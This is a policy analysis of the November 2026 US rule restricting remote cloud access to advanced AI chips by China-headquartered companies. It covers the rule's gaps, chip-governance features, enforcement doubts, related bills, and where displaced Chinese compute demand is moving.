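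The rule depends on where a customer is headquartered, which is a poor measure of danger. If a hospital group in Shanghai wants 800 H100s to analyze scans, its foreign provider has to apply for a license, while a reckless start-up in Munich can rent a hundred times as many without one. These errors are tolerable if the main worry is China's military, but for someone worried about accidents or misuse by any developer, the rule covers only part of the problem, and not necessarily the largest part.

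The test might also encourage companies to move their headquarters. A company whose founders left Shenzhen and set up a new parent company in Singapore could fall outside the test if no Chinese owner kept control. BIS would have to decide whether the company had really moved its headquarters or had only changed its address.

The rule also doesn't reach chips outside US jurisdiction, but this gap is limited because the US claims jurisdiction over many foreign-made chips whose factories use American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this provision when it formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. A chip that TSMC makes for a European designer could therefore be subject to the remote access rule. Huawei's chips are the main exception in practice, especially those it rents out inside China.

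The licenses for the five countries could still affect the Munich company indirectly. A Malaysian provider that wants new chips now has to apply to BIS, and BIS could require the provider to identify every large tenant, including German ones, as a condition of approval, though the rule doesn't oblige BIS to do so. Such a condition would not cover older chips, providers with American parents, or providers in countries that need no destination license.

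### Where a governed chip would help

The rule depends on facts about chips, customers and their work. Built-in features could supply only some of them.

| What BIS needs to know | What a governed chip could show |
|---|---|
| Whether a chip is still in the licensed country | Location verification can confirm this within its margin of error |
| Whether the tenant's parent company is in China | Nothing |
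| Whether the tenant uses more than 12,000,000 TPP | A meter could show how busy the chips are; only the provider knows for whom |
| Whether the work is a recommender system | A meter that classified workloads might help, if it could tell one neural network from another |
| Whether a data center has taken on a Chinese customer since the sale | A sudden change in workload might be a clue, but so might a new customer from anywhere else |

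Location verification would therefore help with diversion but not with remote access. Offline licensing would give BIS more leverage over providers. BIS can currently threaten a provider only with penalties and the loss of future chips, but with expiring permits it could shut down the installed chips of a provider that ignored the February deadline. The United States would then have the power to shut down commercial data centers all over the world, which many host governments would find unacceptable. Offline licensing would also give buyers who dislike governed chips a stronger reason to avoid them than location checks would.

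### Were the earlier rentals legal?

Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's statements about past conduct "significant but contestable". The statements concern data centers that let Chinese companies use their chips before the rule existed. In the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says that exporting advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China already required a license.

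Whether a deal needed a license depends on how the word "for" is read. On a narrow reading, a license was needed only if a Chinese company or its subsidiary received the chips. This fits Grunewald's account, in which renting was generally legal as long as the chips' owner had no Chinese parent. On a broad reading, a license was also needed when a Malaysian company bought chips for its own data center on behalf of a particular Chinese tenant. On that reading, some of the largest deals might have been illegal from the start.

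The 2009 and 2014 opinions leave the question open because they protect a company that sells computing capacity but don't clearly address the exporter who sold it the hardware. A provider could have been free to rent out its chips while its supplier needed a license to ship them. BIS's conduct is evidence against the broad reading. The agency knew about many of these deals, rarely restricted them and has now written a new rule to cover them, which would seem unnecessary if the old rules already did.

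The uncertainty could weaken the 90-day procedure. To get a license, a provider must tell BIS which Chinese customers it has been serving and with how many chips. If BIS believes that some of those arrangements broke the law, applying means admitting to them. A cautious provider may prefer to drop the customer quietly, which would suit BIS, but a less scrupulous one may keep the customer and not apply.

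### Doubts about enforcement

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to a press release from BIS, which is responsible for enforcing it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS staff will have to interpret the rule, process the applications and investigate violations, though outside authorship doesn't in itself make a rule bad.

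Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, gives a more specific reason for doubt. It cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, then held up the company's addition to the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. On November 23, after the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive became public, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the list. If the reports are right, BIS had the power to act against one of the best-known suspects and chose not to use it, and a broader rule would not have changed that.

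The additions in November show that the department can move quickly when it has political support. That is encouraging for enforcement in high-profile cases, but less so in routine ones. BIS officials now have to find out who is behind customers in Johor, Bangkok and São Paulo, often with no right to enter the building. The Entity List works against a provider that needs American chips and banks, but less well against a small reseller that can close and reopen under another name.

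It will also be hard to tell whether the rule is working. EconoTimes notes that BIS has not published any estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies were renting when it acted. A fall in known rentals could mean that Chinese companies have lost access or that they have become better at hiding their rentals.

To estimate what enforcement could achieve, Rhodium compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. In one scenario, Washington takes a transactional approach and steers Chinese tenants towards the big US cloud companies. The American lead then peaks at 7:1 in 2027 and falls by 2030 to 5:1, or to 3:1 if China makes many more of its own chips. In the other scenario, Washington enforces its controls robustly, and the lead in 2027 doubles from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030 it would be between 5:1 and 17:1, again depending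 on Chinese production.

The doubling comes from a scenario that combines strict limits on remote access with a crackdown on smuggling and an end to H200 sales, so the rule could account for only part of it. Rhodium expects a muddled course between the two scenarios, partly because the administration fears Chinese retaliation. Case-by-case licensing would let the administration follow either scenario, or change its mind, without amending the rule.

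### The Remote Access Security Act and other bills

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind US export controls, to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly. BIS based its November 2026 rule on the same 2018 law, which let it skip the usual public comment period. However, BIS had to tie the control to the movement or use of a chip abroad.

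The difference matters most for data centers inside the United States. If Oracle installs a chip in Texas and rents it to ByteDance, it has not exported the chip or transferred it within a foreign country, so the rule appears not to apply. A statute granting direct authority over remote access would close this gap. It would also be harder for a later administration to abandon than the AI Diffusion Rule was, although officials could still decline to use that authority.

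The Senate does not appear to have passed the bill. If it doesn't before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it and win another House vote. The AI Overwatch Act, which also deals with remote access, may have a better chance of passing because it has entered the negotiations over the annual defense bill.

Moolenaar and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced a more modest measure in June. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), their Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. It could help a provider that suspects a customer but worries about breaching confidentiality. But a provider that earns most of its revenue from that customer would be unlikely to report it.

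The sponsors of all these bills talk mainly about China. But direct authority over remote access could in principle support a rule for tenants of any nationality, depending on how Congress defines the users it covers. Commerce could then require American providers to report all very large training runs, including those by a company from Munich. It would need a different justification from the one it gave in November, which was based on where the company is headquartered.

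## Where demand goes when renting is restricted

By December 5, 2026, the remote-access rule had been in force for just over two weeks. Data centers that already had large Chinese customers could keep serving them until February 17, 2027, while they applied for licenses. The rule therefore first affected deals that hadn't started and money that investors hadn't yet spent.

### The first weeks

Moonshot gave up its planned lease in Indonesia in the same week that the US government announced the rule, according to two sources in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the US contract price of about $120 million for 1,000 B300s over three years, the deal's $150 million would rent about 1,250 chips, roughly six times what a provider may supply without a license. Moonshot had not planned to use them before 2027, so it lost only future capacity.

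Asian providers have begun offering Western customers the capacity they had promised to Chinese ones. Stan's source for this is Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. Jain says that neoclouds across the region have too much capacity, but would not name any sellers or buyers, so it is unclear how many providers have found new tenants. B300 rents fell by 53 cents an hour in the weeks to November 24 but were still 58% higher than a year earlier. New B300 servers also remain scarce, with waits of 26 to 40 weeks. The surplus seems to consist of machines that providers had already installed or ordered for Chinese tenants.

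This surplus has lowered rents, which would save the company in Munich about $1.2 million on a three-month run with 1,000 B300s. By excluding customers from China, the rule has made renting abroad slightly cheaper for everyone else, including companies that want to avoid a meter.

Host countries have more to lose. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centers and cloud projects made up 35% of all the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about $29 billion. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not fled, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. Huxiu relays reports that lenders have already frozen loans to some projects in Southeast Asia.

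Mustaffa quotes an unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data center project as saying that up to half of the capacity operators had signed for in the region "may not happen." The manager also said that operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients. The forecast therefore looks like a worst case in which no other clients take the Chinese share.

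Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The figure would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. Chinese-linked operators are the most exposed, because they may lose their main customers and don't qualify for the exemption that American companies get. US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators and were considering selling all four, probably for less than they could have asked in October.

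The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more in the worst case, if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot must be counting at least one release between Kimi K2 and K3 as major to get the six-month figure, because Huxiu dates those two models to July 2025 and July 2026.

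Z.ai, another Beijing developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but had not done so by November 26. One of The Business Times' sources blames the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation (training a model on a more capable model's answers). The rule came too late to explain much of the delay so far, but the same source says it could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

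### Chinese-made chips

Work displaced by rental restrictions had little oversight even before it moved. A provider in Johor or Jakarta knew how many chip-hours its Chinese tenant used, and the US government could threaten the provider's supply of chips. The host government usually did little to oversee the work. In early 2026, Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary for Nvidia chips at the FBI's request and found only empty server racks (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*).

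Work that moves to Chinese chips inside China runs on hardware with no American governance feature, and the provider is under Chinese jurisdiction. Chinese authorities can supervise the work, but no foreign government can demand the provider's records or cut off its supply.

DeepSeek has gone furthest in this direction. Huxiu reports that its 1.6-trillion-parameter model, V4-Pro, completed post-training on about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Post-training refines a model after the main training run and usually takes much less computation, so this doesn't show that Huawei's chips can train a leading model from start to finish. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it said a shortage of high-end computing power limited how much use V4-Pro could handle, and that prices would fall once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume.

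There are far too few Chinese chips to replace the rented ones. Chinese firms are thought to rent the equivalent of one million H100s abroad. Going by Garcia Herrero's performance estimate for the 950DT and the Siyuan 590, a chip from another Chinese designer, Cambricon, replacing them would take between 2.2 and 4 million of either chip. By peak speed alone, even the older 910C is about three quarters as fast as an H100, which would lower the number to 1.3 million. But this spring ChinaTalk counted domestic chips equivalent to only about 900,000 H100s in all of China.

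Chip production is the bottleneck. AI chips compete with phone and car chips for the limited capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The November rule also makes it harder to use factories elsewhere, because TSMC and Samsung now need a license to make advanced chips designed in China. Space and electricity are easier to find. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, plans 800 megawatts of data centers and completed the first 120 megawatts within a year.

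### Banned chips rented inside China

A Chinese company can also rent Nvidia chips that someone has brought into China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes one such deal, based on financing documents seen by Bloomberg. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 B300 servers in the western city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan, or about $65 million. The servers' owner, a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor, had bought them from a firm that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. The owner had pledged the servers and the Moonshot contract to a bank as security for a loan.

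Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the owner and had no part in the financing. After Bloomberg asked about the deal, Moonshot's name no longer appeared in the records. Bloomberg could not determine whether anyone had obtained a US export license for the servers. Nvidia says the firms involved are not its customers.

The deal came three months before the rule, so the rule can't have caused it. If the documents are accurate, they show that demand was already going to banned chips while renting abroad was lawful. Bloomberg estimates that the rent in Qingyang was about 4.5 times the US rate. The 32 servers would hold 256 chips, only slightly more than a foreign data center may supply without a license.

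For foreign governments, a move to smuggled Nvidia chips in China is about as bad as a move to Huawei chips, because nobody outside China has a claim on the provider's records and the chain of owners is hard to follow. But smuggled Nvidia chips could carry governance features, which Huawei's would not. A mandatory location check could reveal that a server sold to a buyer in Malaysia was now in Qingyang, and an expiring license could stop it working. Restricting rentals therefore makes these features more useful, because it pushes some customers towards the smuggling that location checks are designed to detect.

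### Smaller leases and other countries

Before the rule, Moonshot wanted to rent at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe, according to a CNBC report relayed by Dobler (2026) in *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa*. Even if these were B200s, which count for less toward the limit than B300s, the order would be at least 24 times the limit. Renting in Europe would not avoid the rule. Garcia Herrero says that deals in Japan are already under review and that ByteDance's data centers in Finland may be affected too.

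A large lease with a US license would be under closer oversight than the old rentals, because BIS would know the customer and the number of chips. Small leases are more worrying. Moonshot mainly wanted the European chips to serve users, though it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. To serve users, Moonshot could spread 8,000 B200s over 24 to 27 unconnected data centers, staying within the limit at each, and no authority would see the total. No such case has been reported so far.

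Malaysia is becoming stricter. According to Stan, it has told its 117 approved data center projects to comply with the US rule and not to host or serve Megaspeed and the six other companies that the United States blacklisted in November. A week before the rule took effect, the government said it was considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of high-performance chips, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24. If such a law covered tenants of every nationality, it could affect the Munich company much more than the US rule does.

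### Doing with less

Some of the displaced demand may disappear because developers need less computing power. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and builds on an existing model. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion parameters. Lower demand is the best outcome for a regulator, because work that a developer no longer needs to do requires no oversight. But it also means a fixed limit on chips restrains developers less each year.

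Distillation was another way to save computing power, and it is becoming harder. Anthropic disclosed in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that losing distillation entirely would increase their lag behind the best American models to nine months, from between three and six, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

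A developer short of chips must also choose between training its next model and serving its current one. Huxiu reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users, whose requests take computing power away from training. ByteDance has slowed the release of its main models and raised prices for developers. Moonshot closed Kimi to new paying members three days after releasing K3.

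Moonshot can reduce its need to rent chips by letting other companies serve its models. It publishes the weights of K3, and companies that earn more than $20 million a year from serving the model must negotiate terms with it. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, counts at least 16 providers outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. The tenant is then an American or other non-Chinese company, so the remote-access rule doesn't apply. This work gets more oversight than it had in Johor, because US authorities have direct jurisdiction over American hosts. Outside hosting also frees some of the developer's own chips for training, where outsiders can see much less.

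### Does restriction build up rival suppliers?

Nvidia and other opponents predicted that restricting rentals would drive customers to Chinese chip makers. Early evidence from outside China gives this prediction little support. When Asian data centers lost Chinese tenants, they looked for American and European tenants for the Nvidia machines they already had. Malaysia was considering Huawei chips before the rule, so if it bought them now, that would be weak evidence that the rule caused the purchase.

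Inside China, the shortage of chips weakens the prediction in the short run. Even before the rule, TrendForce expected domestic suppliers to dominate the country's high-end market. If Huawei can already sell every advanced chip it makes, another customer mainly raises the price or takes chips from someone else. The prediction is stronger over several years, because assured demand makes it easier to finance new factories, and each developer that adapts its software to Huawei's Ascend chips has less reason to return to Nvidia. DeepSeek has published some of its low-level software for Ascend, which makes the switch easier for others. The rule can speed up this shift, but DeepSeek and Beijing were already moving toward domestic chips before it.

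Supporters of restriction can reply that Chinese developers will have less computing power in the meantime, even if some demand moves elsewhere. By the Institute for Progress's projections, losing the foreign clouds would cut China's total from 4.6 million H100 equivalents to 3.6 million at the end of 2026, and from 8.8 million to 6 million a year later. If the reduced total kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 8.8 million about nine months late. If companies replaced half of what they lost each year by other means, the delay would be about three and a half months.

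This calculation assumes that the United States grants no licenses and that Chinese production doesn't speed up in response. It also treats all computing power alike, though training the largest models could suffer more because Chinese firms rented abroad mainly for training.

This delay comes with a loss of information. If a developer lost 1,000 chips in Johor and replaced them with the equivalent of 500 in Ulanqab, it could do half as much work, but no foreign provider would have a record of any of it. That tradeoff is good for a government that mainly wants to slow Chinese AI, but worse for one that mainly wants to know who is training what.

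If a future rule stopped the Munich company from renting abroad, it could still buy governed chips at home, which Moonshot cannot do. Most companies in its position would dislike the meter but probably accept it, because the alternative might be to pay several times the normal rent for smuggled chips or to send their work to a Huawei cluster in China. The share of Chinese demand that becomes hidden therefore likely overstates what would happen with companies that are free to buy governed chips.

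### What the figures could show by mid-2027

Events since November 19 show that the rule can stop a planned lease and unsettle lenders. It is unclear how much computing power Chinese companies have lost, because existing tenants may still be using their chips, and any AI model affected by a loss of chips might not be due for release for months.

A slowdown in Johor would not be enough to show that the remote-access rule was working, because it could have other causes. Before the rule came out, Nvidia had already told providers to limit their Chinese business, and Oracle had dropped its lease with Tencent. In November President Trump also announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centers abroad. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian research house, estimates that the restrictions could affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects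 in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026).

Garcia Herrero suggests watching rents, Malaysia's server imports, license approvals, canceled leases, and whether big American cloud companies take over the space Chinese tenants leave. The table combines some of these with measures of where demand has gone.

| Figure | Latest position | How to read it in mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses to serve Chinese tenants | Existing providers have until February 17 | Many approvals would mean that little demand had to move. Few applications and few departures would suggest that providers were ignoring the rule. |
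| Price of a B300 server in China | Up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price | A wider gap would suggest that chips had become harder to get. A narrower one could mean more smuggling or better Chinese chips. |
| B300 rents | $7.19 an hour on November 24 | A further fall in Asia but not in the United States would suggest that Chinese tenants had left and nobody had replaced them. |
| Release dates | GLM-5.5 is overdue; Moonshot released K3 in July 2026 | If no major Kimi model appears by July 2027, Moonshot's forecast will have come true, though the loss of distillation could be part of the reason. |
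| Training on Chinese chips | DeepSeek has reported success with post-training | A leading model trained entirely on Huawei chips would show that developers have a real substitute. Output figures would show how many of them could use it. |

The two prices are most informative together. If B300 rental prices fall in Malaysia while server prices rise in Shenzhen, Chinese companies are probably losing access to foreign computing power faster than smugglers and Huawei can replace it. If both prices fall, only information on smuggling and on Huawei's output could show which of the two had replaced the lost computing power.
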